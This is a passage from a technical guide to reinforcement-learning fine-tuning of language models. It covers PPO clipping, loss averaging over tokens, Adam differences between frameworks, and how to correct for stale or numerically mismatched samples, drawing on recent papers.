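The clip function returns w if it lies inside the range and the nearest bound if it doesn't. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, which allows a log-probability to fall by 0.22 or rise by 0.18. Outside the range, the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero. The objective uses this term only when it is smaller than the unclipped term.

The table shows the four cases outside the range for two tokens from the worked example. The second token of response A had an advantage of 1.015 with a value model, and every token of response D had −2.0 with RLOO:

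| Advantage | Change in log-probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.015 | +0.3 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.22 | None |
| 1.015 | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 | Raises the probability |
| −2.0 | +0.3 | 1.35 | −2.70 | −2.40 | Lowers the probability |
| −2.0 | −0.3 | 0.74 | −1.48 | −1.60 | None |

The gradient is zero only when the policy has already moved a token's ratio past the bound in the direction its advantage favours. In the second and third rows, the ratio has moved the wrong way, and the gradient pushes it back. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights. For a token with a negative advantage, the push grows with the ratio and has no upper limit. The training program verl therefore adds a second bound by default, which Lambert lists as dual clipping at 3. With this bound, a token with a negative advantage and a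 ratio above 3 contributes no gradient.

The ratios can still leave the range despite clipping. A single large step, the gradients of other tokens, or the optimizer's momentum can push a token's ratio past the bound. A KL penalty in the loss still acts on clipped tokens because it is outside the minimum.

The original evidence for ε = 0.2 comes from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on these tasks, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3, while the best KL penalty reached 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because one task went far worse than random. These results are good evidence that repeated steps need some limit, but weak evidence that 0.2 is the right value for a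 language model.

### Minibatches and repeated passes

On the first step after collecting a batch, the policy still has the same weights as π_old, so every ratio is exactly 1, clipping has no effect, and the update is the plain policy gradient. Lambert points out that code that takes only one step per batch can therefore leave clipping out.

If the ratios at the first step differ from 1 by more than rounding error, dropout may be on, the temperatures may not match, or the program may have taken the old log-probabilities from the generation software.

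A program can take further steps by splitting the batch into minibatches, passing over it again, or both. OpenAI's 2019 code shuffles the responses before each pass, so the minibatches differ from one pass to the next. The summarisation run had one minibatch and four passes, so three of its four steps used responses from an older policy. The *DAPO* run used each response once but took 16 steps per batch, so its last minibatch trained a policy 15 steps newer than the one that generated the responses.

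If collecting and scoring a batch takes 70 seconds and one pass of updates takes 30, four passes over one batch take 190 seconds, while four fresh batches with one pass each take 400. But the later passes use the same responses and advantages, so a response that scored well by luck is made more likely four times. As the policy moves away from the one that sampled the batch, the probability ratios also correct less well for the difference, and more tokens fall outside the clipping range, where they may contribute nothing to the gradient.

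Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common. InstructGPT made one pass over each batch and the summarisation reproduction made four, and both runs worked. One pass is the safer start, especially with a reward model, because training also reinforces its errors. More passes are worth testing when generation clearly limits the speed of the run. The fraction of tokens affected by clipping then shows how much of the batch still contributes to the later steps.

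### Clipping the value loss and the gradient

In a run with a value model, the program trains it on the same minibatches. The clipped value loss for one token is

½ · max( (V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε_v, V_old + ε_v) − target)² )

Like policy clipping, value clipping has no effect on the first step, when V equals V_old. Huang and colleagues found it in OpenAI's code and reproduced it, but didn't test what happens without it. If the value model learns too slowly, the clipping limit is worth loosening or removing.

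The program multiplies the value loss by a weight, which was 0.1 in the summarisation run, and adds it to the policy loss. If the policy and value models share a network, this weight sets the balance between the two losses. If the models are separate, the weight hardly matters, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which cancels any constant factor.

Gradient clipping is separate from PPO's clipping, which drops individual tokens from the gradient. The program computes the length of the whole gradient and, if it exceeds a limit, often 1.0, scales every entry down by the same factor. With that limit, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its length and keeps its direction.

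With Adam, gradient clipping mainly protects against rare large gradients. Suppose the gradient for one weight has long been 1 and then jumps to 10 for one step. With Adam's usual settings, that step is about 1.8 times the normal size, and momentum carries part of the jump into later steps. Clipping the jump back to 1 prevents both effects. If the gradients exceed the limit on every step, clipping scales them all to the same length. Adam cancels this scaling, so halving the limit changes almost nothing. If the program clips the policy's and value model's gradients together, a jump in the value loss also shrinks the policy's update.

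### Two versions of Adam

The same Adam settings can produce different updates in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. Both start at zero, so Adam corrects for this by scaling them up early in training. It then divides the corrected m by the square root of the corrected v plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. PyTorch adds the constant after correcting v, while TensorFlow adds it before, so the same setting makes the constant effectively about 32 times smaller in PyTorch on the first step. This difference shrinks to almost nothing over the first few thousand steps.

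The difference affects weights with small gradients. With the constant at 0.00001, a weight whose first gradient is 0.000001 moves by 9% of the learning rate in PyTorch and by 0.3% in TensorFlow. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves by nearly the full learning rate in both.

Huang and colleagues met this problem when they reproduced OpenAI's 2019 style-writing runs, which used a learned reward model. They recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's TensorFlow program and trained on the same data with two versions of Adam in PyTorch. After two epochs, the policies had moved by different amounts:

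| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

All three used PPO's clipping with ε = 0.2 and had probability ratios outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the choice of Adam implementation barely affected final performance. For GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's implementation caused early spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model, which reached 17.5 in one run.

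A learning rate copied from an old TensorFlow run may therefore be too aggressive in PyTorch. A TensorFlow-style version of Adam closely reproduces the old behaviour. Warming up the learning rate gradually should also make the early updates smaller, although Huang and colleagues didn't compare the two remedies. In the *DAPO* run, the learning rate warmed up over the first 20 rounds of sampling, or 320 optimizer steps, and then stayed at 0.000001.

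### Averaging the loss over tokens

The program has to combine the losses of all tokens into one number. There are three common ways to do this. It can average within each response and then across responses, as GRPO does. It can average over all tokens in the batch. Or it can add up the token losses and divide by a constant, such as the number of responses times the length limit, as in Dr. GRPO. For a batch with one response of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, and a length limit of 1,000, the weights are:

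| Method | One token of the short response | One token of the long response | Long response's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Per token over the batch | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 99% |
| By a constant | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 99% |

Every response in the worked example has three tokens, so every method gives each token a weight of 1/12 if the constant is based on the three-token limit.

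Dividing by a constant matches the policy gradient, in which the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging over all tokens in the batch differs only by a factor that those tokens share. This factor depends on the average response length, so each token gets less weight in a batch of unusually long responses. Averaging within each response changes the relative weight of responses, which has no basis in the derivation.

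Published formulas and code sometimes differ in the details. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group of responses, so a token still counts for less when the responses to its prompt are long. Lambert's version of the same method divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

Micro-batches can also change the method by accident. If the two responses in the table fall into separate micro-batches, and the program averages over the tokens in each one and then averages the results, the tokens again get weights of 0.05 and 0.0005. To avoid this, the program has to count the tokens in the full batch before computing any gradients.

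### How averaging affects response length

If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, per-response averaging gives each token −0.1 in a 10-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, before the division by the number of responses. The update suppresses the tokens of the short wrong answer 100 times as strongly, so long wrong answers become relatively more common. Among correct answers, the update favours short ones because their tokens get larger rewards.

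Liu and colleagues found this bias in GRPO and in open-source PPO implementations, including SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They argue that part of the growth in response length reported for DeepSeek's reasoning model may come from this bias rather than better reasoning. The bias could also explain why wrong answers were so much shorter in their Dr. GRPO run.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems grew by only 5%, from 281 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO to 295 later in training, while correct answers stayed at 212.

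*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes how much the bias matters for GRPO. It argues that responses with positive and negative advantages usually balance within a step, so their opposite effects on length largely cancel. The bias should shorten responses when most answers are correct and lengthen them when most are wrong. This could explain why the measured effects differ so much between runs.

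*DAPO* initially averaged the loss per response, which hardly penalised the gibberish and repetition often found in very long responses. Switching to a per-token loss slowed the growth of entropy and response length. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose only from 41% to 42%, so *DAPO* recommends the change mainly for stability.

Weighting tokens equally can let a few long responses dominate the gradient and make it noisier. Dividing by a constant or by the batch's total token count is still the better default for reasoning runs, where lengths vary widely. The choice matters less when all responses are short, as in the summarisation run. With a reward model, responses may instead grow longer because the labellers preferred longer ones, and changing the average won't fix that.

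### Later changes to clipping

With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper bound at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore restrains improbable tokens much more than probable ones, which reduces exploration. *DAPO* raises the upper bound on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called clip-higher. If a token's probability rose to the bound in every batch, it would take about 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old bound and 16 with the new one. The lower bound stays at 0.8, because loosening it would let updates push token probabilities towards zero.

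In the DAPO run, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2, as this explanation predicts. Clip-higher kept entropy from collapsing, and accuracy rose from 36% to 38%. It also helped prevent entropy collapse in NVIDIA's run. Both runs scored responses with programs rather than a reward model. Using clip-higher with a reward model calls for caution, because a higher bound could also help the policy learn an exploit faster.

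*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response. Its argument is that the score belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. A response of T tokens has the ratio

s = ( π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so 1,000 ratios of 1.01 give 1.01, whereas their product would be about 21,000. If s leaves the range in the direction the advantage favours, the entire response drops out of the update. The default range is 0.9997 to 1.0004. At the upper bound, the total probability has risen by 49% for a 1,000-token response and by 0.4% for a 10-token response.

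Lambert explains that GSPO was a response to large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network and tend to have erratic token ratios. In an outside test on mathematics with one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but removed the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped. Every ratio inside the default clipping range is within 0.04% of 1, so removing the weight should make little difference. The result suggests that any benefit from GSPO comes from dropping whole responses, but it doesn't show that GSPO beats token-level clipping.

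GSPO also keeps the length bias, because its gradient gives every token in a response the same factor, s · A / T (*HISPO*, 2026). According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, GSPO clips far more tokens than GRPO, which lets responses with positive advantages dominate the gradient and makes responses steadily shorter. *HISPO* proposes correcting segments of a response separately, since one ratio can't distinguish between parts of a long solution.

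Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), from the company MiniMax, addresses a different problem. When PPO clips a rare but important token, such as the start of a useful reasoning step, that token stops contributing. CISPO limits the weight and keeps the gradient:

c · A · ∇log π_θ,  with c = clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

The program treats c as a constant. With a cap of 2, the token with a ratio of 1.35 and an advantage of 1.015 gets a weight of 1.37, whereas PPO gives it a weight of zero. Unlike PPO, this method doesn't stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved far, so making many passes over one batch is riskier.

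DPPO, a 2026 method, uses the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. It drops a token from the update once the token's probability has moved more than 0.2 in the direction its advantage favours. A token at 0.01 could then rise to 0.21 in one batch, while one at 0.9 could fall only to 0.7.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared these rules using the same objective, optimizer and advantages. They took one step per batch and computed the ratios from the sampler's recorded probabilities, so the ratios differed from 1 only because the sampler and the trained policy differed. On a small model that learned arithmetic puzzles, training with PPO's or DAPO's clipping did not collapse when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps. With either rule, it did collapse when the sampler used low-precision numbers or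 had random noise added to its weights. With DPPO, training collapsed after about 160, 80 and 20 steps at three rising levels of noise. With importance weights capped at 2, the rule they also use for CISPO, training remained stable at the lowest level but collapsed after about 180 and 40 steps at the two higher levels.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B with a very imprecise sampler, capped weights reached 12% training accuracy, and every other existing rule ended below 5%. Marek and Ryabinin's method reached 30%. They deliberately made the mismatch severe and were promoting their own method, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would rank in a normal run. The results still support PPO's clipping for its original purpose, since a sampler that is many steps old creates the same kind of gap as taking many steps on one batch.

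*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-off behind all these designs. Tight clipping stabilises training but wastes samples and limits exploration, while loose clipping makes updates noisy. Taking one step per batch on recent samples mostly avoids this trade-off because the ratios stay close to 1. With several steps per batch, PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2 is a reasonable start, and the upper bound is worth raising if entropy falls too fast on a task with an answer key. GSPO and CISPO are mainly worth trying on large mixture-of-experts models whose token ratios are unstable.

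## Correcting for stale and mismatched samples

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. The importance ratio corrects for the optimizer steps taken since the program collected the batch. The sampling distribution can differ from the current policy for two other reasons. The generation software may be using weights that are several updates old, because keeping all the hardware busy requires generating responses ahead of training. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

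### Synchronous and asynchronous schedules

In a synchronous run, training waits for the last response in the batch, and generation then waits for the new weights. An asynchronous run does both at the same time on separate GPUs. Suppose generating a batch takes 60 seconds and updating on it takes 40. A synchronous run then takes 100 seconds per batch, and an asynchronous run takes 60. But while the trainer updates on batch 10, the generator is writing batch 11 with the weights from before that update. Every response therefore comes from weights that are one update old by the time the trainer uses it.

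The lag is the number of updates between the weights that generated a response and the weights it is used to train. A queue of finished responses increases the lag. Some systems load new weights while responses are still being generated, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The lag is only a rough measure of staleness, since ten updates at a high learning rate change the policy more than ten at a low one.

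The main evidence with a learned reward comes from Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, more efficient RLHF through off-policy asynchronous learning*. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task and had the policy generate between 1 and 64 minibatches before training on them. PPO's results got worse as the samples got older. Online DPO, which samples two responses, lets the reward model pick the better one, and trains the policy to widen the gap between their log-probabilities, was the most robust to old samples. Larger policies were also more robust, but larger reward models didn't help. With a lag of one update, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow instructions 40% faster than in a synchronous run and performed equally well at the end.

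With a reward model, a lag of one update is therefore reasonable if generation and training take similar amounts of time. If generation takes 90 seconds and training takes 10, overlapping them saves only a tenth of the time, and moving GPUs from training to generation would help more. Longer lags need more care. In the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues, which scored responses against an answer key, training was unstable without a KL penalty.

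### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes rounding errors smaller. But a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and small differences in one layer carry over to the next.

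Generation software uses kernels designed to produce one token at a time quickly, while training software uses kernels that process the whole response at once. Even the same kernel may split a sum differently when the batch size changes, so the probabilities computed for a response can depend on which other responses share its batch.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the generator and the trainer agreed almost exactly at most positions in a sentence. At one position, however, the generator's most probable token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by a blank line. In a run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch could approach 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

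The gaps are larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference in the scores that select the experts (the parts of the network a token passes through) can send a token through a different one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which chooses four experts in each of 24 layers. The generation and training software chose different sets in 3.7 layers on average, and they agreed in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. The table compares the log-probabilities of the 256 most probable tokens at 6,000 positions, with a conventional (dense) model as a control:

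| Model and positions | Standard deviation of the gap | Gaps above 0.5 | Gaps above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Mixture of experts, all positions | 0.336 | 9.87% | 1.52% |
| Same experts in every layer | 0.240 | 4.51% | 0.47% |
| Different experts in seven or more layers | 0.457 | 18.48% | 3.73% |

Choosing different experts makes large gaps more common but can't explain all of them, since the gaps are three times as wide as in the dense model even where the choices agree. Different choices earlier in the response may still affect those positions, but Yu and colleagues could not separate this effect because almost every token followed some disagreement.

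Small per-token gaps can add up over a long response. If the trainer's log-probability is higher by 0.001 at every one of 5,000 tokens, the total gap is 5, and the two programs' probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Over a 53-token summary, the same constant gap would change the probability by only about 5%. If the gaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total over 5,000 tokens is typically about 0.07, a difference of about 7%. Mismatch is a much greater concern for long reasoning responses than for the early RLHF tasks.

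### Splitting the ratio in two

Write π_s for the sampling policy, the distribution that actually produced the tokens. The full correction for a token is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, which splits into two factors:

π_θ / π_s = (π_θ / π_old) · (π_old / π_s)

The left factor, w, is the usual importance ratio, and the right factor, m, is the mismatch ratio. In a synchronous run, m reflects only numerical differences. In an asynchronous run, the trainer usually computes π_old with its own weights at the start of the update, so m also reflects the lag.

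Some programs recompute π_old in the trainer and clip only w, which leaves m uncorrected unless they add a separate weight. Others bypass this step, use the probabilities the generator recorded, and clip the product w · m. Bypass saves a forward pass, but numerical differences between the generator and the trainer then count towards the clipping limit. Suppose a token's log-probability was −2.0 in the generator, −1.9 in the trainer at the start of the update, and is −1.8 now. Both w and m are 1.105, and their product is 1.22. If the token has a positive advantage and the upper clipping bound is 1.2, bypass removes it from the update, although training has raised its probability by only 10.5%.

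### Training without any mismatch

The clearest way to measure the harm from mismatch is to compare against training without it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* does this with a generation program called VeXact, which runs the same model code and kernels as the trainer and fixes the order of every sum, so its token probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The comparison runs used vLLM instead, and all runs trained on mathematics problems with an answer key.

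One pair of runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with plain REINFORCE and one update per batch, one using vLLM and the other VeXact. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its 2024 AIME score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Since each update used fresh samples, neither staleness nor repeated passes could have caused the vLLM run's decline.

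GRPO's clipping didn't prevent the problem. With Qwen3-1.7B and batches split into four minibatches, the reward stayed at about 0.93 in the VeXact run. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

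Recomputation fails because its ratio divides by a probability that the generator never used. The KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed flat during the first 700 steps of that run, even as the reward fell, because both sets of probabilities came from the trainer and so the divergence did not measure the mismatch between trainer and generator.

Bypass uses the right denominator, but the trainer still computes gradients for its own version of the policy, so some updates that raise a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the generator. In a test on the first ten steps of a school mathematics run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, and the update for one can easily move another the wrong way. The collapsed runs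 are therefore stronger evidence of harm than this test.

### Capping weights and dropping samples

The textbook correction is to multiply each token's loss by m. This corrects the choice of that token but not the chance of reaching the text before it. Weighting the whole response by the product of its mismatch ratios corrects both, but this product can become as extreme as the product of importance ratios. Programs therefore limit the weights in one of these ways:

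- Truncation replaces m with min(m, C), often with C = 2. Every token still contributes, but tokens above the cap get too little weight.
- Masking drops tokens whose ratio is too large, and in some versions too small. This removes outliers completely, along with anything useful they contained.
- Rejection drops a whole response if its total mismatch exceeds a threshold. This wastes all the time spent generating it, and long responses are more likely to exceed the threshold.

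Token-level weights need only one extra calculation per token if the program already has both log-probabilities. In a run that uses bypass, computing the weights requires the forward pass that bypass was meant to skip.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models trained on school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three seeds:

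| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token weights capped at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens outside a fixed range masked (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Response weights capped | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Responses with large weights masked | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
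| FP16 in both programs | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated cap (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last method is their own, calibrated importance sampling (CIS). It starts from the observation that a fixed cap treats confident and unconfident tokens differently. Let p be the trainer's probability for a token and ε the difference between the two programs' log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). Then

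m = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

With ε = 1, m is 2.55 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of ε was nearly the same at every level of confidence, so an ε of 1 is about equally unusual for both tokens. A fixed cap of 2 would limit only the first. CIS instead caps m at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), which is 3.07 for the first token and 1.02 for the second. It stops tightening the cap once 1 − p falls to 0.005. Without this limit, the cap acted on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities, and the first model's accuracy fell to 29.0.

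CIS came first on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was only 0.4 to 0.9 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. Most differences on the last two models are also too small to rank the methods. Effects were larger on the first model, where lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.9, far below the untrained model. Keeping CIS's upper cap but raising the smallest weights reduced it to 6.0. Small weights belong to tokens that the generator was much more likely to sample than the trainer, so these results suggest that such tokens must not count in full.

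The responses in these runs were short, averaging about 128 tokens in a sample from the trained Qwen1.5 model, so the comparison provides little evidence about how response-level weights behave over thousands of tokens.

The zero-mismatch experiments allowed longer responses, up to 8,192 tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B, the method that came closest to the VeXact run both capped token weights and rejected responses with a large total mismatch. Rejecting responses based on m worked better than using w · m, which also includes the changes that training was supposed to make. The thresholds came from earlier papers, and there is no principled way to choose them without an exact run for comparison.

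For a dense model in BF16, a cap of 2 on token weights is a reasonable first choice because it is simple and loses little data. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same cap was barely better than no correction in two of Yu and colleagues' three cases, so it is worth testing outlier masking or CIS from the start.

### Matching the arithmetic

Weights only limit the damage from mismatch. The other approach is to reduce the mismatch itself. Making both programs compute every sum in the same order, as VeXact does, removes it completely, but this is slower because the fastest kernels adapt the order to the batch. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, put the average slowdown from exact matching at about a factor of two. Because of this slowdown, an exact generator is most useful for short runs that test whether mismatch is causing a problem.

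A less demanding option is a more precise number format. Neighbouring numbers differ by up to 0.8% in BF16 and up to 0.1% in FP16, another 16-bit format. Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed using FP16 for both generation and training. But FP16 covers a much narrower range, so very small gradients can become zero. When Gu and colleagues stored the trainer's weights in FP16, they ran into numerical failures that didn't occur with BF16. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 improved average accuracy by 0.3 points or less. FP16 may reduce rounding errors, but it doesn't ensure that the two programs route tokens to the same experts.

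Routing replay addresses that problem directly. The generator records which experts it used for every token in every layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. This requires extra storage and data transfer. With 24 layers, four experts per layer and one byte per choice, a 5,000-token response needs about 480 kilobytes, and a batch of 8,192 such responses needs about 4 gigabytes. Replay doesn't remove the other numerical differences. Yu and colleagues didn't test it, so we can't tell from their results how much of the mismatch it would remove.

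Many teams want to generate in lower precision because it is faster. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, which halves the memory needed for the weights, but neighbouring numbers differ by up to 12.5%. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it at NVIDIA on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,000 tokens. For the dense Qwen3-8B-Base, using FP8 in the main layers made generation 10% to 20% faster. Storing the attention cache in FP8 as well raised the gain to 44%, because more responses fitted in memory at once. If generation takes 70% of the running time, a 44% gain in generation speed makes the whole run about 27% faster.

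With token weights capped at 2, the 8-billion-parameter model learned as well with FP8 generation as with BF16. Without the weights, its accuracy was noticeably lower. The capped weights weren't enough for the larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. With BF16 training and FP8 generation, the divergence between the two programs kept growing. Around step 700 it jumped above 5, and accuracy and response length dropped sharply. An earlier test of the same combination, with smaller batches, had matched the BF16 run, so this kind of failure may not show up in a short trial.

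When Qiu and colleagues used FP8 in the trainer too, the run followed the BF16 baseline. Training in FP8 didn't make the updates noticeably faster, so its main benefit was that both programs made similar rounding errors. A version that also used the narrower-range format for gradients trained well for about 500 steps, then collapsed as gradients in the expert layers exceeded the largest number the format can store. Using BF16 for the part of the model that selects experts reduced the mismatch, while raising that part to 32 bits added little.

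Gu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, in which the trainer uses the generator's low-precision arithmetic in the forward pass but keeps a BF16 copy of the weights and computes gradients at higher precision. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, average mathematics scores were 52.1 with BF16 throughout, 45.7 with low-precision generation alone, and 51.2 with their method, which trained 1.3 times as fast as BF16. They also changed the clipping and dropped responses with extreme ratios, because low-precision generators sometimes produce long stretches of repeated or garbled tokens. These changes may account for some of the 5.5-point gain over low-precision generation alone.

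These experiments support generating in low precision for dense models, provided token weights correct the mismatch. For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer should also use the generator's low-precision arithmetic, or the run needs a stronger correction than capped token weights.

### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch is as much an optimization problem as an arithmetic one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. Capping token weights at 2 prevented the collapse, but most of the other weighting and masking rules they tried only delayed it. Switching to FP16 didn't prevent it either.

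Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch low for much longer. The mismatch is therefore probably not just background noise from rounding, which shouldn't depend on the size of the updates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects. Their analysis also shows that a lower rate helps with noise in general, because halving the rate roughly halves the progress from each update but cuts the harm from noise to a quarter.

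Training with a low learning rate from the start wastes time, so they lower it only when a sudden rise in response length suggests that trouble is likely. In their case, the length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. They show that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, because the chance that the two programs would have reached different text grows with every token, and these growing errors add up over the response. Tripling the length therefore raises the limit ninefold, although the actual error may be far below it.

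The schedule sets an interval of 1.8 times the step at which response length surged, then halves the learning rate once per interval until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, length surged near step 110. An interval of 204 steps prevented the collapse, but 250 was too late. For the 8-billion-parameter model, length surged at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 therefore comes from the same two runs on which the schedule succeeded. Both models belong to one family, so the factor would need to be tested on any other model.

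These results seem to conflict with the VeXact experiments, where removing the mismatch was enough to prevent collapse at an unchanged learning rate. Both can be true if numerical differences start the problem and large updates amplify it. Either removing the differences or making the updates smaller would then keep the run stable. Running Zhang and colleagues' setup with an exact generator would test this. If the run still collapsed at step 300, the mismatch would be a symptom of some other failure in the optimization.

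The schedule is very easy to implement, and it raised accuracy further even when the token cap had already prevented the collapse, so it makes sense to use it alongside the token weights rather than in place of them. Response length is a less useful trigger when the reward model favours long responses.

### Training directly on old samples

All these methods try to make the samples look as if the current policy had written them. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, change the objective instead. Their method, OAPL, maximises the score minus a penalty for distance from the sampling policy. The best policy under this objective has the same exponential form as under the ordinary KL penalty, which gives a target for every response:

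β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_s(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x)

V is a baseline that the program estimates from the group as β · log of the average of e^(r/β). The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 with β = 1, V is 1.05, so the targets are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. Training raises the probability of the best response until it is 2.6 times the sampler's probability and lowers it if it goes higher, whereas PPO's clipping only stops raising it. The loss needs no importance weights, because the policy that satisfies the equation for every response does not depend on which policy supplied the responses.

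In the mathematics experiments, OAPL trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and sent new weights to the generator only every 50 updates. Averaged over three runs, it still beat a GRPO baseline on all three groups of competition problems, although the baseline used importance weights and had a lag of at most one update. Training also remained stable with 100 updates between transfers. In a coding experiment, OAPL trained a 14-billion-parameter model on two fixed sets of responses, with a lag of about 400 updates. The model matched DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO, but used about 200,000 responses instead of DeepCoder's 650,000.

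The saving in responses is less certain than it looks. Ritter and colleagues first removed the prompts that the starting model never solved, then made four passes over the second set and reported the best of four checkpoints. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with a lower figure. The theory also has a gap, because the experiments used different values of β in the baseline and the loss, so the targets no longer correspond to a valid probability distribution.

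Still, the results show that a run can survive a long lag. This is consistent with earlier findings. Pan's runs survived a lag of up to 192 updates with capped weights and a lower sampling temperature, and Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO's clipping handled old weights much better than numerical errors. Staleness comes from the training updates themselves, and a rule that limits how far the policy moves can contain it. Numerical mismatch is present before the first update and can grow with response length, so a run that tolerates a lag of 50 updates may still fail because of a low-precision generator.

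OAPL uses the sampler's recorded probabilities directly, which might reduce this risk, but Ritter and colleagues didn't compare it with an exact generator or test it with FP8. Like the other 2026 experiments on mismatch, theirs used tasks with checkable answers. For training with a reward model, the closest evidence on staleness still comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues. Their results support a short lag and give less reason to trust PPO with a long one.

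## How the settings shape the trained model's behaviour

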